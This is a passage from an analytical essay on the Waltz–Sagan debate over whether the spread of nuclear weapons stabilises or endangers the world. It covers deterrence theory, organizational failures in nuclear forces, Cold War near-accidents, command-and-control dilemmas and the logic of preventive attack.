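Finally, the spread has to be slow. Waltz preferred gradual spread to both no spread and rapid spread, because governments need time to get used to the weapons and to the limits they impose. He never said how fast would be too fast, though he remarked that it would be surprising if the number of nuclear-armed states doubled from seven within the 1980s. The actual pace has been far slower. In *Waltz Responds*, a later reply to critics, he attributed this to most countries feeling secure enough without the bomb, not to the Non-Proliferation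 Treaty.

Woods thinks these reservations reveal Waltz's doubts about the people in charge, because if nuclear weapons make every government careful, the speed of their spread should not matter much. Woods traces the doubts to a belief, shared with the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, that human nature is flawed. A simpler explanation is that new nuclear forces start out small and badly protected, and more of them would be in this risky early stage if several rivals armed at once. But Waltz also says that states need time to learn, which is odd given his claim that the damage a few warheads can do is obvious.

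### Five supposed dangers, and blackmail

People who fear the spread of nuclear weapons usually say that the new owners will be unlike the old ones. Waltz addresses five versions of this worry.

One objection is that the new nuclear states may be bitter enemies with a common border. Waltz replies that the Soviet Union and China were bitter enemies with a very long border, and that bitterness between nations seldom makes them willing to run high risks. Arabs and Israelis had limited their wars even before Israel could strike back with nuclear weapons. The Soviet–Chinese example is weaker than he suggests, because their troops fought on the Ussuri River in 1969, five years after China's first test, although the fighting stayed small, which is consistent with his theory. Neighbours also have very little warning of an attack, which makes it harder to avoid firing on a false alarm, and his reply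 does not address this problem.

New owners may also have weak or unstable governments. Waltz discusses Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom Western writers then often cited as irrational rulers. Amin stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Gaddafi accepted mediation after Egypt bombed a Libyan airbase in 1977. Both men wanted to stay in power. Waltz asks whom the factions in a coup or civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at. He also thinks that unstable governments rarely start weapons programmes, which take many years to produce results. But he concedes that a state could begin a programme in calm times and fall apart later, and that one side in a civil war might use a warhead on the other's stronghold, which he calls a national rather than an international tragedy.

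Waltz worries even less about radical regimes. He says that few states have stayed radical in their foreign policy for long, and that those with nuclear weapons have extra reason to be careful because others watch them closely. In a later essay, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he adds the case of China, whose foreign policy stayed cautious through the violence of the Cultural Revolution. This is probably his best example, since American officials had dreaded a Chinese bomb for much the same reasons that their successors gave for fearing later newcomers.

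The fourth worry is that regions with several nuclear-armed states would lose the simplicity of a two-sided contest. Waltz says that relations among nuclear powers stopped being two-sided as soon as Britain got the bomb. The Soviet Union had to consider British, French and Chinese forces as well as American ones, which complicated its calculations and, in his view, strengthened deterrence. But all of those forces were directed at the Soviet Union, and Britain, France and the United States did not fear each other, so the case provides little evidence about a region with three mutually hostile nuclear-armed states.

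The fifth is that soldiers rather than civilians may control the weapons. Waltz points out that civilian control was doubtful in the Soviet Union and that China's military and civilian leaderships had fused. He expects generals to be cautious anyway, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. Sagan attacks this answer more than any of the others.

Waltz thinks nuclear blackmail works only in special circumstances. A state may succeed if it alone has the bomb. Truman's threats may have helped to get Soviet troops out of Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A state may also succeed if it has already made heavy sacrifices in a conventional war, which makes a threat to escalate believable. This is perhaps why Eisenhower's threats over Korea worked in 1953. The following January his secretary of state, John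 Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation for much smaller provocations, but the Vietnamese communists took the French fortress of Dien Bien Phu that spring anyway. An Arab state that threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank would not be believed, because it could not carry out the threat safely.

Nuclear weapons could also help an aggressor keep what it has already taken. Waltz wrote in the joint book that if Iraq had seemed to have a few bombs in 1990, the United States would have had to handle the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. The bomb would then have prevented the war to free Kuwait, but not the invasion. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he says that nuclear-armed countries "do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries". Yet the same essay counts six American invasions in twenty years, and Russia has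 since invaded Ukraine. The claim holds up much better for attacks on other nuclear-armed states.

### More owners, but still two poles

Waltz argues that the spread of nuclear weapons would not change the number of poles, because separate nuclear forces do not add up to a large one, even among allies. Technology matters more than numbers, and a few warheads would not give Pakistan or Israel a superpower's resources.

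This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If a few warheads deter even the strongest state, then France could protect itself from the Soviet Union without being a pole. An essay published by E-International Relations argues that if nuclear weapons make war very unlikely whatever else is true, the number of great powers no longer explains much about peace. Waltz could reply that weaker states still depended on a great power for conventional defence, trade and diplomatic support. Poles would then still matter for much of international politics, but not for whether nuclear-armed states go to war.

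He also expected a regional nuclear war to stay regional. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided great risks in their own crises and were unlikely to take greater ones in other countries' crises. He wrote that "the world will not end" if states with few nuclear weapons use them, since they could do less harm outside their borders than a superpower could.

Waltz weakens this point a little by saying that small nuclear-armed states would still want a great-power patron. A nuclear-armed Israel, for example, would want signs of American approval to make its threats believable and to keep the Soviet Union from interfering. Patrons that have given such signs may find it hard to withdraw. Waltz was also writing just before scientists began to publish estimates of how far smoke from burning cities could cool the climate. Those estimates are still disputed, but if the higher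 ones are right, a nuclear war could destroy harvests in distant countries that were not attacked.

### When both sides are afraid

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, thinks Sagan did not criticize Waltz strongly enough. In his National Interest review of their joint book, he points out that Sagan's complaints are mostly about bad management. If every state had well-protected weapons that never went off by accident, Sagan would seem to have no objection left. Trachtenberg thinks such a world would still be dangerous.

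Waltz asks who would dare to start a war that could bring nuclear retaliation. Trachtenberg answers that wars often have no clear starter. In 1939, Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland. Neither wanted to fight the other that year, but they went to war because neither would give way. If both had had nuclear weapons, it is hard to say which would have been deterred. Each would have been afraid, but would also have known that the other was afraid and could have tried to exploit that.

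Disputes would then become what the American strategist Thomas Schelling called "contests in risk-taking". If two states are sliding towards nuclear war, and one will give way when the risk reaches 2 per cent and the other when it reaches 5 per cent, the bolder state wins, but the world has run a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. The loser then has a reason to hold out longer next time. States could once use military strength to judge roughly who would have to yield, but they can infer little from it when both sides have secure nuclear forces, so a reputation for recklessness becomes valuable.

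Berlin shows how the roles of attacker and defender can blur. Khrushchev first threatened the Western position there in late 1958. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a book review roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, explains that the city lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger communist forces, so the West could only have rescued it by going on the offensive. The United States might have had to send a division up the autobahn to defend the status quo.

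Trachtenberg also reads the Cold War differently from Waltz. Soviet policy hardened after the first Soviet test in 1949, when Waltz would expect more caution. In 1962 the Americans accepted a showdown over Cuba although Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought from the start that it could well lead to general war. Eisenhower privately expected to use everything the United States had if war broke out in Europe, which fits poorly with Waltz's expectation that leaders would use only a few warheads, and judiciously. In Trachtenberg's view, crises ended safely until about 1963 largely because the United States was still clearly stronger. After that, the superpowers had political understandings that removed the main causes of dispute. So the peace owed less to mutual deterrence than Waltz thought, and new nuclear rivals might lack both a clearly stronger side and such an understanding.

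The evidence from 1949 weakens Waltz's case less than the rest does, because the Soviet Union had not yet met his conditions. It had only a few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to the United States. But Waltz also claims that merely having nuclear weapons makes a state cautious, and the 1949 evidence does weaken that claim.

Waltz's best answer was already in his 1981 paper. He agreed that once both sides had secure forces, resolve mattered more than numbers, and used Glenn Snyder's phrase "balance of resolve". But he thought both sides could usually tell which had more resolve, because a state normally cares more about keeping its territory than another cares about taking it. When Hungary rebelled in 1956, Dulles assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not interfere. Soviet probes in Berlin were tentative and reversible. Waltz said nuclear weapons push states to grope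 towards agreement about whose interests are vital, because the alternative is to fight over it.

If Waltz is right, most contests in risk-taking barely start. His answer is strong for undisputed homelands but weak for places like Berlin, where each side thought it was defending something. It also brings him closer to Trachtenberg, since both think stable deterrence between the superpowers depended on an understanding about who controlled what. Waltz thinks fear of the weapons tends to produce such an understanding, while Trachtenberg thinks it had to be negotiated and might not have been. The superpowers took about fourteen years after the first Soviet test to reach theirs, during which they went through the Korean War and crises over Berlin and Cuba, and every new pair of rivals would have to reach its own.

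### How close to zero

Waltz later wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". He and Robert Art had already called the chance of a superpower war "practically nil", in a passage Mueller quotes in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. Neither phrase gives a numerical probability, which matters a great deal when the loss is so large.

If two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 10 per cent chance per decade of a war that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives per decade. If both then acquire nuclear weapons and a war would kill 50 million, the chance of war must fall below 0.2 per cent per decade to reduce the expected loss. A fall to only 1 per cent would make the expected loss five times as large, even though war would be ten times less likely.

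It is hard to tell from experience whether a pair of states has a 1 per cent risk of war per decade or a 0.2 per cent risk. The pair would get through eight decades without a war about 92 per cent of the time at the higher risk and about 98 per cent of the time at the lower, so the long peace between Washington and Moscow would be likely at either level. Regional evidence has the same limitation. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict in the Middle East* (1991), a study held in the US Defense Department's reading room, backed Waltz, arguing that major wars between states had disappeared wherever nuclear weapons had arrived, though guerrilla war and terrorism had not. Its evidence covered only a handful of regions, for a few decades at most.

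A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That standard is slightly too strict for Waltz, who never said that nobody would use nuclear weapons again. A single warhead fired in a regional war would not refute him, but the destruction of several large cities would, and by his own account nobody can rule that out.

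Waltz recognized that someone might prefer a higher chance of less destructive wars to a lower chance of more destructive ones. He replied that the great powers had effectively lost this choice when the United States built the bomb. But other states could still choose. Argentina and Brazil, a pair he likened to Pakistan and India, both gave up their nuclear programmes around 1990 and have not fought each other since.

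## Sagan's argument from how military organizations behave

Keeping a nuclear force that can survive an attack and never goes off by mistake takes a great deal of dull work. Crews have to hide missiles, guard warheads, test alarms and follow checklists for decades. Waltz expects them to do this well because their country's survival depends on it. Sagan doubts they will, because of how large organizations, and armed forces in particular, behave.

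### What organization theory adds

Organization theory is the study of how routines, limited attention and internal rivalries shape what large organizations do. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan uses it to question the assumption that states reliably act in their own interest.

Sagan starts from bounded rationality, an idea associated with the American social scientist Herbert Simon. People in a large organization usually mean to act sensibly, but they cannot collect and weigh everything that matters, so they take shortcuts. They follow standard procedures instead of thinking each case through. They often accept the first option that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". They look for trouble where they were trained to look. They may also focus on a narrow goal and forget its purpose. For example, an air force that measures itself by how many bombers are ready to fly may never ask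 how many would survive a surprise attack.

Sagan also expects units within an organization to fight over their own interests. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, observed that sales and production departments quarrel in every firm, and that doctors, nurses and administrators quarrel in every hospital. He attributed these quarrels to people's different jobs rather than their personalities. Military services likewise compete for money, and a navy can pursue its own interests intelligently and still harm the country. Within a service, the people who operate a weapon often want different things than their commanders do.

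Sagan argues that what a state ought to do does not predict what its military will do, and he accuses Waltz of confusing the two. Even calm, intelligent leaders who order a safe arsenal might not get one. His argument therefore differs from the common worry that some leaders are too stupid or unstable for deterrence to work.

In 1979 Waltz wrote that his theory did not need states to be rational, because those that did badly would "fall by the wayside", much as badly run firms go bankrupt. Sagan accepts this but uses it against Waltz, pointing out that a nuclear-armed state may fall by the wayside by using its weapons. A nuclear war could destroy the state's neighbours too, whereas firms can usually survive a competitor's bankruptcy.

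Sagan applies this argument to the three requirements for stable deterrence: no preventive war, forces that can survive an attack, and no accidental or unauthorized use. He thinks officers are more willing than civilians to recommend preventive war, but most of his evidence about how arsenals are run day to day concerns survival and accidents.

Much of that evidence is American, both because more American records are open and because Sagan regards the United States as a hard test of his theory, since it has a professional military under strong civilian control. He argues that if such a military leaves its weapons exposed or mishandles them, others are likely to do worse.

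That inference is sound for survival but weaker for accidents. In the 1960s the United States had about 30,000 warheads and for years kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. A less disciplined country with ten warheads in a vault might have fewer accidents because it handles them less.

### Why armed forces may leave their weapons exposed

Waltz thinks nuclear forces are easy to protect, but he also complains that the superpowers built far more weapons than deterrence required, which he blames on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan asks why fuzzy thinking should only ever produce too many weapons. It could just as well produce badly protected ones. He gives five reasons to expect this when officers are left to themselves:

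- Concrete shelters and missile-carrying trains are expensive, and they take money from the missiles and aircraft that officers value more.
- Protecting weapons often requires new missions and new units, and services resist anything that departs from their traditional work.
- Officers who expect to strike first, or to launch as soon as they get warning of an attack, see little need for weapons that could survive one.
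- Units follow routines that are slow to change, and an enemy can learn to recognize them.
- Organizations tend to correct mistakes only after a failure, which in this case could be a successful enemy attack.

The last reason is the most important. Organizations usually correct their mistakes by learning from failures, as airlines do after crashes, but a country that discovers its weapons were vulnerable only when an enemy destroys them has no chance to use the lesson.

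The clearest American case is Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran most of America's long-range nuclear weapons. In a crisis, SAC planned to send its bombers to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The routines dated from the Second World War, when nobody was threatening its long-range bomber bases from the air. By the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union could destroy the bombers on the ground. Air Force regulations made this easier by requiring each base to concentrate its facilities to save money on pipelines, utilities and roads.

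Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, pointed out the danger. SAC officers resisted because they feared that the study would invite more interference, damage morale and embarrass the Air Force before Congress. The analysts eventually bypassed them and briefed senior Air Force leaders. SAC changed its plans only after that, basing the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in flight.

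The Navy was almost as reluctant to accept Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, although such missiles became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. In the early 1950s senior admirals worried that missiles would take money from ships, and said SAC should pay for any that went to sea. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines existed to sink ships with torpedoes. Supporters of the missile inside the Navy had to seek an endorsement from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

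The Air Force was also slow to develop the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Edmund Beard, whose history of the programme Sagan relies on, concluded that the United States could have had one considerably earlier if the Air Force had been less devoted to bombers. As late as 1956 General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC, ranked the ICBM sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The Air Force funded it properly only after the Killian Committee called for it to be a national priority and civilian officials threatened to give the programme to a separate agency.

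The bomber case supports Sagan best, because the weapons already existed, analysts had identified the danger, and SAC still resisted the remedy. The ICBM case is less relevant to whether a force would survive an attack, since the earliest ICBMs were slow to fuel and easy to destroy on the ground. It is better evidence that a service will neglect a new weapon that competes with its favourite one.

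Waltz could reply to all three cases that the United States did end up with forces that could survive an attack, and that nobody attacked it in the meantime. Sagan answers that outsiders forced these changes on the military, and that many states have neither an organization like the RAND Corporation nor civilians with the authority to overrule a general. He may underrate how much rivalry between services can help. Once the Navy had a missile that an enemy could not find, it had a strong incentive to tell Congress how vulnerable the Air Force's bombers were.

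### Evidence from other militaries

Soviet forces revealed secret missile sites by following their usual routines. When they secretly deployed missiles in Cuba in 1962, construction crews laid out the air defence batteries in the same "Star of David" pattern they used at home. American analysts recognized it, along with familiar slash marks on the missile pads. Inside the Soviet Union, crews surrounded secret ICBM silos with triple fences and built access roads with wide curves for the long missiles. The fences protected the warheads from thieves but also helped the Americans find the silos.

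The Soviet navy made a worse mistake. In the early 1970s it sent many unencrypted messages to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, assuming the cable was safe from American spies. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. The crew of the American submarine *Halibut* found and tapped it. The United States could then learn when and where Soviet missile submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and keep an attack submarine behind each one. The Soviet General Staff kept using the cable until an American spy told Moscow about the tap.

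This counts against the view that submarines make retaliation certain. The Soviet Union still had a deterrent in its large force of land-based missiles, but a state that relied on two or three submarines could lose its whole deterrent through one such leak.

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but had no second-strike force it could be confident in until the early 1980s. The officers in charge of its missiles kept asking for more but did not try, on their own initiative, to make the existing ones harder to destroy. China successfully camouflaged missiles and based them in caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report in 1975. Submarine missiles also lagged behind land-based ones because of the army's interests. Sagan acknowledges that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution contributed to the delay.

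The Chinese case supports both arguments. The military neglected the survivability of its nuclear force for years, as Sagan would expect, even after border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. But the Soviet Union never attacked the exposed force, which fits Waltz's view that an enemy will hold back if its attack might leave a few missiles intact.

Sagan takes one example from a conventional war. In June 1967 Egypt had about twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that fear of them was deterring an Israeli attack. But during the crisis the Egyptian air force parked most of its planes wing tip to wing tip, which made them easy to launch but also easy to hit. It flew patrols at dawn, when it thought an attack most likely, and routinely ended them at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the planes were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast.

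The same carelessness could ruin a nuclear force, although an attacker would have to worry about even one surviving weapon, whereas Israel did not need to destroy every Egyptian plane. Routines are therefore most dangerous when they leave all the weapons vulnerable at once, as they might if a state kept its few warheads at sites built to the same plan.

North Korea made a mistake of that kind before it had a bomb. In the early 1990s it tried to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon site, but its engineers, who had trained with Soviet specialists, copied the Soviet design for storage buildings, including its pattern of round and square holes. American intelligence recognized the design at once. A mobile missile is much easier to hide than a waste store, though, so the episode is better evidence about keeping a weapons programme secret than about protecting a finished arsenal.

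### How careful organizations have accidents

Experts on dangerous technology disagree about how safe it can be. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes a description of the two main schools. High reliability theorists think that good design and management can make even extremely hazardous operations extremely safe, while normal accident theorists think that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, high-technology systems.

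High reliability theorists recommend backup devices, learning by trial and error, and a strong culture of safety and discipline. Waltz's confidence in new nuclear states makes most sense if these work. Perrow, who gave the pessimistic school its name in his book *Normal Accidents*, thinks they cannot work well enough in systems that have two features:

- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand.
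- *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in between.

Tight coupling may keep operators from noticing unexpected interactions in time. They can stop and work out why two unrelated parts have failed together if the system is slow. In a fast system, they may intervene before they understand what has gone wrong and make things worse, according to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's work. Nuclear forces are often both complex and tightly coupled. They contain many people, sensors and weapons, and states design them to respond quickly because an attack might destroy them.

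Backup devices can make a system safer, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a warning device fails one time in a hundred. Two independent devices would both fail one time in 10,000, and three would all fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single event disables them all, the chance of total failure cannot fall below one in 1,000, however many devices there are. Each added device also makes the system harder to understand.

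Sagan found an alarming example at Thule in Greenland, where the United States built a large radar station to warn of Soviet missiles:

1. SAC planned to launch its bombers on warning of an attack, so it needed to know what it would mean if the radar station suddenly went silent. The cause might be a broken communication link or a Soviet bomb.
2. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) put sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion.
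3. SAC wanted its own check as well, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base.
4. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear bombs.

If the bomber had crashed at Thule and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar station would have gone silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would not have answered. All three checks would have pointed to a Soviet attack. Sagan says that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined this possibility.

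In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash on the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Designers had tried to prevent one, so the feared sequence was less likely than the crash itself. Civilian leaders cancelled the airborne alert that year, but SAC kept planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

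Backups also appeal to people for reasons that have little to do with safety. After an accident, managers want to be seen doing something, and a new device may bring a unit more money and staff. Sagan later applied his argument about backups to guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warns that adding security forces at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. An extra guard might help a thief or assume that someone else is watching. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that managers need to think about such effects, but notes that Sagan's argument does not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Similarly, Sagan gives good reasons to examine each safety device, but not to expect most of them to do more harm than good.

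The other two remedies also have problems. Senior officers often prefer to blame an operator because this is easier than changing a bad procedure and protects their own reputations. Operators know this, so they have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. A strong organizational culture can make people careful, but it can also make them dismiss critics and cover up failures.

### Two incidents from the Cuban missile crisis

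Sagan searched formerly classified archives to write *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. Two of its best-known cases come from October 1962, when the United States had raised its alert level because of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

One began around midnight on 25 October, when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a black bear. He raised the alarm for sabotage, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, a klaxon that meant the Soviet Union had attacked. Sagan told Racket, in *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, that the pilots believed it and started their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth for confirmation and learned that there was no war. According to NTI's *When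 a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, an officer then had to drive onto the runway to stop the nuclear-armed planes from taking off.

Nobody had anticipated that an incident at a fence in Minnesota would lead pilots in Wisconsin to start their engines, and the pilots had no time to investigate, so the case fits Perrow's theory well. The incident was not as close to starting a nuclear war as the titles suggest. The planes were interceptors, built to shoot down enemy bombers, and would not have attacked the Soviet Union. The more immediate danger was that their pilots, convinced that a war had begun, might have mistakenly used nuclear weapons against an American aircraft.

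The other incident happened at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Ten ICBMs there were normally used for testing, and one was due for a test flight that week. When the alert began, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on the other nine, but nobody cancelled the test. At four in the morning on 26 October, crews launched the tenth missile over the Pacific without further orders from political leaders in Washington. Those leaders did not know about the launch and were watching for signs that the Soviet missiles in Cuba might be ready to fire.

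Sagan worries that Soviet intelligence might have known about the warheads and the alert, seen a missile leave the base, and concluded that an attack had begun. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, retold the incident in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) and pointed out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962, so it may not have been able to see the launch in time to misread it. The base was following its schedule, as it was supposed to, and the schedule had nothing to do with the crisis.

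People who trust nuclear organizations can read the bear incident as a success because a commander checked the alarm before the planes left, while Sagan can read it as luck because the commander might not have checked in time. A third incident supports Sagan more clearly. On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack, and control-room officers had mistaken it for a real one. They discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

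Waltz replies that states learn, and that fear of a nuclear disaster makes leaders careful. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept control of their weapons when the weapons were crudest and relations were at their worst, and asks why new owners should find it harder. Leaders did learn something from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the next year Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for communicating quickly in a crisis. But fear helps only with dangers that somebody has noticed, and nobody at Volk Field had noticed the faulty wiring.

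Sagan found much less learning in the military commands than among presidents. The responsible commands did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg and NORAD, because they either did not report the problems to senior officials or did not recognize them as serious. American forces repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973.

Waltz's other evidence is that no accident has yet started a nuclear war. UNIDIR compares this reasoning to that of a Thanksgiving turkey that takes each feeding as more evidence that the farmer means well. Like the long peace between Washington and Moscow, the record is consistent with very different levels of risk. Even if the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the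 next 77 years.

### Weapons that always work and never go off by mistake

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it gives the order, even after an enemy attack has killed its leaders and cut its telephone lines. It also wants them never to work without an order. Most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma.

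Keeping warheads in a vault, separate from their missiles, makes an unauthorized launch difficult, but an enemy might then prevent retaliation by destroying the vault or the road from it. A coded lock could also prevent retaliation if everyone who knows the code is dead. A government can avoid that by giving the codes to officers in the field, but then it has to trust every one of them not to launch without authorization.

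Specialists call measures that make weapons usable "positive control" and measures that prevent their use "negative control". Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, says governments are essentially choosing when to remove the negative controls and let whoever holds the weapons use them. Even the best locks only delay a determined user. Poorer countries can use simpler safeguards, such as requiring several people to act together.

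Crises push governments and officers to make sure that their weapons will work. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. This broke the safety rules, and when investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

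Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear a coup, yet he delegated control of biological and chemical weapons. Optimists expect such fear to make dictators keep nuclear weapons under tight control. According to Sagan, during the Gulf War of 1990–91 Saddam gave senior officers of his Special Security Organization authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. A broken communication link could have been enough to persuade them.

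It would have been easy to make that mistake. On 28 January 1991 American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington to ask about it. After another large explosion, someone announced on an open radio channel that Kuwait had been "nuked". Saddam's decision shows that fear of losing the leadership in a first strike can outweigh the fear of disobedience. It does not show that dictators will hand nuclear weapons to the regular army, because he chose officers he trusted.

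### Whether small arsenals are easier to control

The political scientist Jordan Seng argued in a 1997 article, "Less Is More", that if complexity causes accidents, as Sagan reasoned, small arsenals should have fewer accidents. A state with a handful of warheads needs only a few people to look after them and can choose those people carefully. It can also hide its weapons instead of keeping them ready to fire immediately, so its leaders have less reason to give launch authority to anyone else.

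Feaver (1997), in *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation*, answered that states with small arsenals still face the always/never dilemma. The fewer weapons a state has, the more it loses if an enemy finds one, and the more it may want to scatter them or delegate authority to use them in advance. Seng is probably right about a small force that stays hidden in peacetime. Feaver's objection is more serious in a crisis, when the state begins to suspect that its hiding places are no longer secret.

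Neither Seng nor Feaver could test much of this at the time. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), a study of regional nuclear powers, notes that Feaver had very little data when he began writing about their command systems in 1992. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) found that detailed research on why states choose particular systems was still scarce. The 2015 study nevertheless concludes that insecurity comes from how a state deploys and plans to use its weapons rather than from having them. If so, Seng and Feaver could each be right about different states, or about the same state in different years.

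Sagan gives several other reasons to expect more accidents in new nuclear states. Some of these states cannot afford good safety devices. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design with so much uranium packed into the core that, one of them said, "It could go off if a rifle bullet hit it." States that build weapons in secret also escape public criticism, and they may be unable to run the full tests that help engineers make a design safe. South African engineers judged that their country's first device could not meet the safety and security standards they were then developing.

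New rivals also have less time to check an alarm. In the bomber age, the United States and the Soviet Union had many hours to check a warning. In the 1960s they had about 30 minutes, and the time fell below ten minutes only in the 1970s, when missile submarines patrolled off their coasts. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan had very short warning times from the start. A short warning time matters much less to a government that does not plan to launch on warning, so Seng's answer works only if new rivals are willing to wait out an attack.

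Waltz asked whom the sides in a civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at. Sagan thinks the question leaves out accidents, which could happen if rival factions fought over a weapons base or a government moved warheads in a hurry. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. Sagan says Nie knew the risks but believed that the weapons programme needed a public success to protect it from political radicals. China then had only a few warheads, so a small arsenal does not guarantee safety.

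Sagan's advice is still close to Seng's view. He thinks the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newest nuclear states, which have very small arsenals, store dismantled weapons away from their missiles, and put civilians in charge of the warheads. He says the safety problems of new owners will "largely remain dormant" until those states deploy fully assembled weapons. Sagan and Seng disagree mainly about whether new owners will keep their arsenals small and unassembled.

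The record so far is mixed. By SIPRI's estimates, Pakistan and North Korea have no deployed warheads, and India and China have deployed only a small share of theirs, as Seng would hope. But even a few deployed weapons need crews, alert procedures and someone with authority to order their use. A state can also move stored warheads to its forces in a crisis, when mistakes would matter most.

Sagan would like the United States to share locks, storage systems and other technology with new nuclear states, provided it improves safety without making weapons quicker to fire. But he fears that such help could persuade them that it is safe to run large arsenals on high alert. They might also refuse it, because explaining how they protect their weapons would reveal where the weaknesses are.

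More recent work emphasizes the danger of having too few weapons more heavily. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, argue that better technology for finding and destroying weapons makes small arsenals harder to protect. States with such arsenals may feel they must use their weapons before they lose them. The book's title recalls an article by Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst who warned in the 1950s that dispersing forces and keeping them alert would deter a deliberate attack but increase the chance of an accidental one. States with large budgets could reduce that trade-off by buying submarines, many warheads and elaborate communications. Narang and Sagan doubt that poorer states with inexperienced organizations can do the same.

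Narang and Sagan also worry more about rulers than Sagan did in the 1990s. His earlier remedy was strong civilian control of the military, but a personal dictator faces few checks and may be the most dangerous person in the chain of command. Narang and Sagan think such rulers are especially likely to want nuclear weapons and especially bad at building them, because they weaken the institutions that a large scientific project needs. North Korea built them anyway, and the safety of its warheads now depends on the same kind of weak institutions. No civilian there can challenge the military as the RAND analysts challenged SAC.

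## Preventive attack on a state that is building the bomb

A state that is building its first nuclear weapon risks being attacked by a rival before it finishes. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop those countries from getting the bomb, and the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the build-up is dangerous

Two governments in a dispute can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, because war destroys lives and wealth. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they may fight anyway is that governments cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. A state that expects to become much stronger will gladly promise not to exploit its new strength, to keep its rival from attacking while it is still weak. Once it is strong, it has little reason to keep the promise,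 and no court can force it to. The rival can foresee this and may prefer a war now to a worse bargain later.

A first bomb can shift the balance of power within months, whereas economic growth shifts it by a few per cent a year, which gives rivals time to adjust. Until the bomb is finished, it does not protect the state building it.

A government has reason to attack if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss it would suffer by attacking. Let q be the chance that the rival gets the bomb if nobody attacks it, r the chance that it gets the bomb even after an attack, L the loss its bomb would cause, and C the loss from attacking. The government then has reason to attack if (q−r)L is greater than C. Suppose L is 100 and an attack would cut the chance of a bomb from 60 to 30 per cent. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 30, so it would be worthwhile if C were 20 but not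 if C were 40.

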